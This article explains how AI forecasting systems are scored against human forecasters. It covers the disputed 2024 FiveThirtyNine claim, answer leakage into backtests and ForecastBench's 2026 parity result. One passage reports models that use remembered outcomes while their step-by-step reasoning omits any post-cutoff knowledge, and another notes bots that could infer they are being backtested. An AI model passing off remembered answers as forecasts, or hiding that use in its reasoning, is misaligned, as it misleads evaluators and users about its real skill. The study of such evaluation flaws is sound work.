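# Language model forecasters: accuracy, calibration and the risks of relying on them

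## How probability forecasts are scored and who the human forecasters are

Language model forecasters are programs that use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of future events. Users ask them about elections, wars, court rulings, interest rates and company results. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right, because an event with a 70% chance may or may not happen. Researchers therefore test forecasters, human or machine, on many questions and compare them with other forecasters on the same questions. Much of the argument about whether machines now forecast as well as people is over which scoring rule to use and which people to compare them with.

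### One question, from forecast to settlement

The online platform Metaculus runs tournaments for people and for bots, automated systems that submit probabilities without human involvement. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, one question in its spring 2026 bot tournament was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" On 4 March the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, shutting it out of government contracts.

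Every question comes with resolution criteria, which fix in advance what counts as Yes. They mattered a good deal here because the designation rested on two statutes, one covering the Defense Department and the other reaching across federal agencies, and Anthropic had to fight them in different courts. A question with the same title also ran in a Metaculus tournament for people, and *Anthropic vs USG* (March 2026) explains the reasoning of a forecaster whom Metaculus paid to compete against its crowd. The forecaster read the criteria to mean that the answer would be No only if neither designation remained in force. The forecaster's simulation of the court cases first gave 14%, assuming that either court could rule on both statutes. After a closer look at the law, it gave 43%. The forecaster adopted that figure, while the Metaculus crowd was at 50%.

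The 43% was the share of 200,000 simulated runs that ended with the designation in force. Of the several ways the question could resolve Yes, the most likely, at about 13%, was that a California judge would block the narrower designation and leave the wider one in place.

That is roughly what happened. The law firm Kilpatrick explained in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) that an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the government-wide designation, and that the California injunction concerned only the other statute. The Washington court set oral argument for 19 May, after the date in the question, and Metaculus resolved the question Yes.

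### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a forecast like this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. The forecaster's 43% scores (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32. The crowd's 50% scores 0.25, and the first simulation's 14% would have scored 0.74. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) use this score in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on questions about the future. They point out that an uninformed 50% always scores 0.25.

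One question shows very little about a forecaster's skill. Had the courts lifted both designations, the 43% forecast would have scored 0.18 and beaten the crowd. The Brier score is useful over many questions because forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on f, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

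Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and plausible-looking rules can lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability placed on whatever happened. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six expects to score 0.72 by honestly writing 17% and 0.80 by writing 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six happen. Each of the six scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other four scores 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.28. If the forecaster had said 60% for all ten, the events that happened would each score 0.16 and those that didn't would each score 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The extra 0.04 is the penalty for miscalibration, which equals the squared difference between the 80% forecast and the 60% of events that happened.

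Ten questions are too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, though. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance will see six or fewer of them happen about one time in eight, by luck alone.

### Calibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the questions

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score for the whole record exactly equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty.

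- Calibration error is the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in each group, squared and averaged over all forecasts.
- Discrimination is the gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, squared and averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus that share. It belongs to the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them.

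In the ten-question example, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, discrimination is zero because there is only one group, and calibration error is 0.04.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. In the spring tournament 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who answered 33% every time would have had perfect calibration. The forecaster could have roughly guessed this rate in advance, since about 70% of the questions on Metaculus' main feed resolve No. The table compares this forecaster with two invented ones on 100 questions, 33 of which resolve Yes. The first invented forecaster gives 60% to 40 questions, 24 of which resolve Yes, and 15% to the other 60, nine of which resolve Yes. The second divides the questions the same way but is overconfident, giving 80% and 5%.

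| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 | 0.2211 |
| 60% on 40 questions, 15% on 60 | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.2211 | 0.1725 |
| 80% on the same 40, 5% on the same 60 | 0.0220 | 0.0486 | 0.2211 | 0.1945 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst calibration of the three but still scores better than the one who always says 33%. Overconfidence can also be corrected by recalibration, which adjusts forecasts using a rule fitted to past errors and might lower an 80% forecast towards 60%. Recalibration can't help the forecaster who always says 33%, because every adjusted forecast would still be the same number. A minister who asked this forecaster about a war and then about a by-election would get the same answer to both. Good calibration is therefore not by itself a reason for deference, which means adopting a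 forecaster's probability in place of one's own judgement. The forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones better than the person asking can.

Brier scores from different tests are not comparable because the uncertainty of the questions differs. On a set of questions where only 5% of events happen, always saying 5% earns 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.1725 but reflects no skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, makes the same point about a cruder measure, arguing that getting 85% of questions right means nothing unless one knows how hard they were.

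### Log scores and relative scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On the Anthropic question, that is −0.84 for 43% and −0.69 for 50%, with zero as the best possible result. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, while the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses another 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% partly for this reason.

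Bots have lost many points on confident forecasts that proved wrong. Metaculus described a 2024 tournament in which one bot gave a 1% chance that a song called "Rockstar" would win a music award, while the median bot gave 62%. The song won, and the bot lost 383 points on that question. It ranked 40th on the bots' leaderboard but first in the comparison with professional human forecasters, partly because the professionals had not forecast on that question.

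Metaculus accounts for question difficulty by scoring forecasters against each other. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. The scores of all participants sum to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. With only two forecasters, it is called the head-to-head score, and for a question that resolves Yes it equals 100 × ln(a/b), where a is the forecaster's probability and b is the opponent's. The paid forecaster's 43% against the crowd's 50% gives a score of −15. An average score of −20 over many questions means that the forecaster gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the opponent did, using a geometric average.

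A good relative score against weak opponents is weak evidence of skill, and Metaculus warns that a Peer score in its bot tournament is not equivalent to the same score on its main site. Relative scores can also encourage people to forecast selectively. The blog post *Scoring Rules* notes that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, compares Brier scores with the community's average, which rewards people for forecasting only where they expect to know more than the community. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their scores, with zero for a skipped question. In spring 2026, a bot with one of the five best averages finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

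### The human yardsticks

"Better than humans" can refer to at least five different opponents.

The weakest human comparison group is the general public. Karger and colleagues surveyed people with little or no forecasting experience and took the median of their answers. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so even this benchmark is somewhat stronger than a typical member of the public.

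The next group is the crowd on a forecasting platform, people who choose to forecast and often track their accuracy. Metaculus combines their forecasts into its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Community Prediction's Peer score averages 14.8, meaning it assigns about 16% more probability to the actual outcome than other forecasters do. It has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

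A market price implies a probability, set by people betting money. In March 2026, a contract on the betting site Polymarket that paid a dollar if Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a deal before 1 May traded at 14 cents, implying a chance of about 14%. Ranking markets above unpaid crowds is the least secure step in this ordering. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which should drive out bad forecasts, but a market with few traders can leave a bad price uncorrected. Karger and colleagues favoured heavily traded questions when they drew from such platforms.

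Individual superforecasters and Pros rank higher. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified and studied. Metaculus picks its equivalent, called Pros, for their track record and clear explanations of their reasoning, and pays them to serve as a human benchmark. Pros are hard to rank against each other. On the 99 questions that ten Pros shared with the bots in spring 2026, the highest scorer averaged 25.3 Peer points (95% confidence interval 18.9 to 31.7) and the lowest 18.6 (10.5 to 26.6), so 99 questions were not enough to establish that one was better than the other.

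The strongest opponent is a team of such forecasters. Metaculus uses the median forecast of all ten Pros as the team's forecast on yes-or-no questions. The Pros had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, while the bots had an hour and a half per question. A test's main result can depend on which of these opponents it uses. That spring, two bots outscored one of the ten Pros, and the other nine Pros outscored every bot.

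### Why a median beats most of its members

On any single yes-or-no question, about half the members of a group beat the group's median forecast. If three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens, the one who said 90% did better than the median of 70%. The median's advantage appears only over many questions, because different members beat it on different questions.

The arithmetic is simplest with the mean, which here is also 70%. The three Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, while the mean forecast scores 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. For any group, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The mean therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. No such exact rule holds for the median,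 but similar reasoning applies, and a single extreme forecast can hardly move it.

A well-calibrated group forecast will usually beat most of the group's members. A member who departs from it by ten points for no good reason gets a Brier score that is 0.01 worse per question on average. To beat it in the long run, a member needs information that the group lacks, and few people have that across a wide range of topics. Metaculus explains that the crowd's forecast is less noisy and less biased than its members' forecasts, and is updated more often. Anyone could score decently by copying it, so many tournament questions keep it hidden for a time after they open.

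Combining forecasts has limits because errors that the members share do not cancel, and adding poor forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast worse. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 head-to-head against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2. In the following tournament, the top ten bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 bots together scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

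### What an AI forecaster does

Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots to compare language models, and their design is close to the simplest possible for an AI forecaster. Each bot reads the question with its background, resolution criteria and fine print, then searches for news and summarizes the results. It passes all of this to the language model in a prompt of about thirty lines.

Before the model gives a number, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. The status quo can be Yes, as it was for the Anthropic designation, which was already in force. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the program repeats the forecast five times and submits a combination of the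 five.

Stronger bots do more at each step, using a program around the model called a scaffold. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, the spring 2026 winner, runs several research processes in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The best open-source entry, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of several companies' models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors overlap less with the others'. Some bots then adjust the combined forecast, for instance by recalibrating it, but bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey disagreed about whether this helps. Several also warned that misreading the resolution criteria causes the worst misses.

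The company FutureSearch let the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten try its system on whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the question was read. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts can't be scored until 2040.

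Work on forecasting with language models picked up between 2022 and 2024, but the early systems were much weaker than current ones. In a 2024 study cited by Karger and colleagues, GPT-4 with a simple prompt was far less accurate than combined human forecasts. Another study that year found that a group of 12 models was about as accurate as a human crowd, but it used few questions. In Karger and colleagues' own comparison on 200 questions, the best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only matched the median of the public and were clearly less accurate than the superforecasters. The gap has since mostly closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind ForecastBench, published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In Wilson's summer results, the bot team and the Pros were 0.26 points apart, a difference well within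 chance.

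## The 2024 claim of a superhuman forecasting bot, and how answers leak into tests

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) claimed that a bot called FiveThirtyNine could forecast as well as a crowd of people. The team built the bot on OpenAI's model GPT-4o at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Other researchers disputed the result within days. Most of their objections apply to any test in which a model forecasts events that have already happened.

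### The bot and its score

FiveThirtyNine searched for news and reasoned from it much as Metaculus' simple bots now do. Its prompt also told GPT-4o to act as a superhuman forecaster, to correct its first probability for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories, and to check the number once more.

Phan and colleagues backtested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already settled, and tried to give it only what human forecasters had known at the time. The questions settled after October 2023, which OpenAI gave as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended. The researchers also limited the search engine to articles published before a set date.

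The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. Accuracy normally means the share of questions on which a forecast lands on the right side of 50%, so the bot's lead amounted to about one question. The bot's Brier score was slightly worse than the crowd's, at 0.0999 against 0.0952. Recalibrating the bot's forecasts with Platt scaling improved its score to 0.0934, which was 0.0018 better than the crowd's.

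Two leaked answers could account for a lead that small. If the bot would have said 50% on two of the 177 questions but learned both answers, its average score would improve by 0.0028, more than the whole lead.

The bot's developers reasoned that crowds are generally superhuman forecasters, so a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman too. They did not claim it was superhuman in every respect. The bot did poorly on very recent events and gave probabilities even for invalid questions.

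### The objections and the replies

Danny Halawi, who had led a similar but more cautious study earlier that year, ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to a comment quoting the result under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. The bot was about as far behind the crowd as it was ahead of a forecaster who always said 50%.

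Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), other critics found that the model seemed to have information about a November 2023 earthquake.

One LessWrong commenter reasonably wanted someone else to repeat Halawi's rerun before trusting it. The rerun also doesn't show why the two tests disagreed. Halawi used the bot's own search code, so any misdated articles could have helped the bot in the second test as well. This is weak evidence that the training data or the choice of questions caused the disagreement.

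FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that the bot beat the crowd only after a recalibration that the crowd's forecasts did not get. This is a strong objection, because human crowds also make systematic errors, and a rule fitted to those errors might have improved their score. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple bots with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. It initially said that the bot had been compared with an average of five random users, but withdrew the claim when readers pointed out the misreading.

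Some doubts came from people trying the bot. One LessWrong user asked whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. Those answers are inconsistent, because a later deadline can't make the event less likely. *AI forecasting bots incoming* also ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader asked FiveThirtyNine and plain ChatGPT whether China would land on the moon before 2050. Both said 85%, so the news search seems to have added little on that question. Neither exercise measures accuracy, but both make it harder to believe the bot was as good as the crowd.

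Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, defended the word "superhuman", and his team said it had screened out leaks more strictly than critics assumed. The critics' assumption was understandable, since the technical report mentioned only the search engine's date cutoff. The LessWrong commenter who first raised the problem later read the code and acknowledged that it did check when an article was last updated, but doubted that this information was reliable. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if Hendrycks or anyone else entered such a bot in its live tournament.

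### Outcomes in the training data

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues examined how an answer can reach a bot during a backtest. One way is that the model learned the outcome in training. Companies publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users that a model may be unreliable about later events, not to guarantee that it knows nothing about them. Some cutoffs cover only the main body of training text, and the company may also train the model on user feedback collected after that date.

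Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023. The model said it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof that its training data covered the meeting, because in October the press had already reported plans for one and the model might have guessed the day.

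A company can also put facts from after a model's training cutoff into its chatbot's system prompt. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff at the time was November 2024. A model's release date is a safer starting point for test questions than its stated cutoff, because most providers do not change a model's weights after release.

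Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff leaves few questions, especially for the newest models. Some researchers have therefore used older questions and told the model to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

Researchers gave nine models about 477 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions settled before every model's training cutoff, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 settled after every cutoff. They told the models to use only what they could have known before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both groups.

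The models scored much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions. The remaining 52% is a share of the original gap, though it is often quoted as a difference in Brier score. In Brier terms, the remaining gap averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length before answering. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes thoroughly.

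Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not mention anything after the cutoff, yet those models still had the larger gap.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scoring 0.136 against 0.204. On questions neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. The reversal is good evidence of leakage, though it comes from only two models and one quarter.

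*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the same kind of instruction on facts, word meanings and counterfactual questions, and found that it only partly worked.

The problem is just as serious for economic data. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model to recall past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Telling it to respect the historical boundary did not stop this, and neither did masking (hiding details that identify a company or a date). A model that remembers last year's inflation figure can "forecast" it perfectly without any skill at economics. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a statistical test of how much a forecast's apparent success depends on memory. The test can expose the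 problem but doesn't remove it.

### Misdated pages and search rankings

A bot that searches the web can find the answer even if its model never learned it. Search engines can limit results to those from before a certain date, but websites update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles carry new sidebars, comments and advertisements.

The LessWrong commenter who questioned FiveThirtyNine's search tested a question from the bot's announcement, on whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Google's top result from before October 2023 was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the prize was announced in October. One result, supposedly from January, highlighted the prize.

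FiveThirtyNine's developers used a filter that discarded articles obviously containing later information. Paleka and colleagues explain that some of these articles slip through, and that removing the rest causes a subtler bias. Suppose an article argued in January that an event was unlikely, and its publisher updated it in March when the event happened. A forecaster working in February would have read the January version and been misled. The filter removes the article altogether, so the bot avoids a mistake it might have made in real life.

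Search results can leak the answer even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, results about American politics ranked high, although the date became politically famous only with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known during the Covid-19 pandemic.

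Correct predictions may also attract more links after the event and rise in search rankings. If Israel did attack Iran, older articles warning of an attack would rank above those that dismissed it, and a bot that read the top ten would lean towards the correct answer without seeing anything written after the attack. How much this helps bots is unknown. Paleka and colleagues call some of their examples strong suspicions, and it is hard to show what a search engine would have returned years ago.

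### Questions chosen because they had settled

A backtest uses only questions with known answers, and that restriction can reveal some of those answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If a bot can detect that it is being backtested in 2025, it can deduce that the answer must be No, because the question could not yet have resolved Yes.

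Halawi's earlier study, which used questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, had the same problem. One question asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could not have settled as No until 2036, so its inclusion meant the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for similar reasons. A bot gains from this only if it knows or guesses that it is being backtested.

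Questions written afterwards from news reports contain other clues to their answers. The news mostly covers things that happened, and it gives details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of that dataset's questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgment subjective. Even simple programs that rely on patterns in the wording got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

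Other questions never get written because of how events turned out. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and nobody later creates a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could have been asked that question and got it badly wrong.

### How much leakage it takes

Suppose that, without leaks, a bot's Brier score is 0.15 and the crowd's is 0.14, where lower is better. If the answers to one question in ten leak and the bot gives them with near certainty, it scores about zero on those questions, and its average falls to about 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The bot now appears to beat the crowd, whose members had no leaked answers to use because they made their forecasts before the events.

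A leak on one question in fifteen is enough for a tie. A partial leak can also help. If an oddly ranked article moves the bot from 60% to 80% on an event that happened, its score on that question improves from 0.16 to 0.04.

The same arithmetic can be applied to FiveThirtyNine. If the bot trailed the crowd on the original 177 questions by the same proportion as in Halawi's rerun, its score without leakage would have been about 0.13. To reach 0.0999, it would have needed full knowledge of the answers to roughly a quarter of the questions. That is a lot of leakage, so part of the difference between the two tests probably came from something else, such as questions in the rerun that were harder for a bot in particular.

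Leakage usually improves a bot's score, so a backtest that the bot loses is more trustworthy than one it wins. Halawi's earlier system scored 0.179 against a crowd's 0.149, where lower is better. Answers leaked in 3.8% of the questions, but this could not have made the gap look much larger than it was, and if anything the true gap was larger.

Paleka and colleagues have no proof that leakage raised any published score, and they claim only that nobody can rule it out.

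### Live questions, frozen pages and older models

Answers can't leak into a test that asks only about events that haven't happened yet. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench this way, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) likewise collected forecasts of economic indicators before the official figures came out.

Testing on live questions is slow. A question about next year takes a year to score, and by then the model may be out of date. Researchers can shorten the wait by asking about next week, but they learn little about longer forecasts that way. Nobody can rerun a live test later under the same conditions, because the web will have changed. Live questions also don't stop a bot from looking up human forecasters' current predictions and copying them.

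A frozen collection of documents makes a test repeatable. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that FutureSearch built. The company wrote questions in October 2025, saved about 10,100 web pages for each, and waited for the questions to settle that December. The final set has 1,417 questions. Bots search the saved pages instead of the live web, so an article can't change after the question opens and a later event can't make a page popular. The company wrote the questions before the outcomes were known, so their wording can't reflect what happened.

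Repeating the same test lets researchers detect small improvements. Given the same research summaries and prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and the older Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.138. A live test could compare the two only if both were available when the questions opened.

Freezing the pages doesn't prevent a model from using information from its training data. Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to draw on events after October 2025. An earlier FutureSearch collection of 299 questions was already unusable for most purposes because the questions predated the training cutoffs of most leading models. A frozen collection therefore becomes outdated as new models come out and has to be replaced.

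The third approach is to use a model trained only on text up to a certain date and test it on later events. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the use of these models in economics, argues that researchers can manage leakage by choosing the right model and research design. Researchers who control the training text know what is in it, and they can use decades of later events as test questions.

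A commenter on FutureSearch's post proposed a large version of this idea, in which Google would train a model on the web as it stood before 2014 and have it forecast the following decade. FutureSearch was interested but pointed out that if the model then trained on its results, it would learn partly how to forecast and partly just what happened in that decade. Testing a model trained on old text also shows only how well that model forecasts, while users want to know about the current one, which was trained on far more text.

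### Where backtests have held up

Developers still use backtests because they get results the same day. A backtest is more reliable for comparing two versions of one bot than for comparing a bot with people. If both versions use the same model and search engine, the leaks help both, and much of the advantage cancels out. Paleka and colleagues warn that it may not cancel entirely, since one version may be better at exploiting leaks.

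They also describe a problem unrelated to leaked answers. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. Before the election, an honest forecaster would average over the two outcomes. A bot that treated one winner as certain would do very well on those questions if it was right and very badly if it was wrong. When many bots are compared, the top-ranked one may well have made such a bet and been lucky. Developers can reduce this risk by testing on several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

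Some teams that took such problems seriously have since done well on live questions. The company Lightning Rod trained a model called Foresight-32B on past events and tested it on held-out questions. The model later reached first place for live sports forecasts on the Prophet Arena benchmark. The start-up Mantic uses backtests to choose between designs and has ranked high in live Metaculus tournaments. The AIA Forecaster, whose developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results in its backtest, came close to market prices on 64 live questions, but that is too few to show whether it or the market was more accurate.

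These successes are a selected sample, because companies are more likely to publicize a backtest that held up than one that didn't. Hobbyists who never built a backtest have also placed in the top five of Metaculus' bot tournaments.

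## ForecastBench and the 2026 claim of parity with superforecasters

Because ForecastBench only asks about events that haven't happened yet, forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected superforecasters' predictions once, in July 2024, while AI teams can enter new systems every two weeks. When FRI announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, it was comparing forecasts made about two years apart on different events.

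### How a round works

Every night, a program collects new questions from nine sources, records the outcomes of old ones and discards any that are settled or badly written. Half of the questions in each round come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI calls these market questions, although some of the platforms pool forecasts without taking bets. The market questions in September 2025 included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026.

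The other half are dataset questions, which the program generates by filling in templates with data from Wikipedia and from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Questions in the same round included whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later, and whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, so some forecasts from the July 2024 round cannot be scored until 2034.

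Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. FRI draws 500 questions ten days before the deadline and publishes them at midnight UTC on the final day, which gives teams 24 hours to submit. Scoring starts after 14 days, and a system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. FRI waits because early rankings are unstable, and they remain somewhat unstable after that. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of FRI's published code and data, reports that about 70% of the top quarter on market questions keep their place after 50 days.

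The main leaderboard, Tournament, accepts any scaffold, tools or combination of models. FRI also ranks plain models separately, and a preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions alone after about ten days. A system's overall Tournament score is the average of its market score and its dataset score. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 57 settled market questions and 521 dataset results, so each market question counted about nine times as much in their score as each dataset result.

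### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

FRI makes scores comparable by subtracting an estimate of how hard each question was. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the platform's forecast on the day the forecasts were due. If that forecast was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.13. If the platform's forecast had been 95%, the difficulty would be 0.0025, and nobody could have beaten it by more than that. FRI then adds the average difficulty of all the questions to everyone's score, which makes the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

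On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830 and the platforms' was 0.1003, according to Dominus. Subtracting the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 from the average difficulty, 0.0769, gives them an adjusted score of 0.0596.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI uses a two-way fixed effects model, a statistical method that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Scores from different rounds can be compared because some models answer questions in many rounds. Suppose the superforecasters averaged 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older model averaged 0.14, where lower is better. On the 2026 questions, the older model averages 0.12 and a new system averages 0.09. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.04 and the new system beats it by 0.03, so the superforecasters are 0.01 ahead, even though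 the new system has the lower raw score.

This calculation assumes that the older model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. If it gets worse as its knowledge goes out of date, the later questions look harder than they are and new systems get too much credit. FRI limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing questions from 2024 and 2026 then requires a chain of several models, and each link adds some error.

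In FRI's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by unadjusted Brier score. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps, but it doesn't rule out that 2026 questions differ from 2024 questions in ways the simulations left out.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown results on a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 becomes 75.6, which is not the percentage of questions they got right.

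A forecaster's index score can change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old. Newer questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty that FRI adds by 37%. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, and neither, strictly, are the gaps in index points between forecasters on different dates.

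### How the gap closed

In the 2024 comparison, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. These were ordinary Brier scores, because everyone answered the same questions. Karger and colleagues also asked the models about pairs of events, such as whether both or neither would happen. The best model scored 0.130 on a set that included these pairs. The superforecasters had not forecast the pairs, but multiplying their separate probabilities, as if the events were unrelated, gave them a score of 0.076.

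| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI, and xAI's Grok 4.20 preview) | 0.017 |

The October 2025 figures come from *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger that introduced the difficulty adjustment. In the year before the post, the public's median forecast had dropped from second to 22nd on the leaderboard. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had answered none of the questions the superforecasters did, so the comparison between them was entirely an extrapolation through other models.

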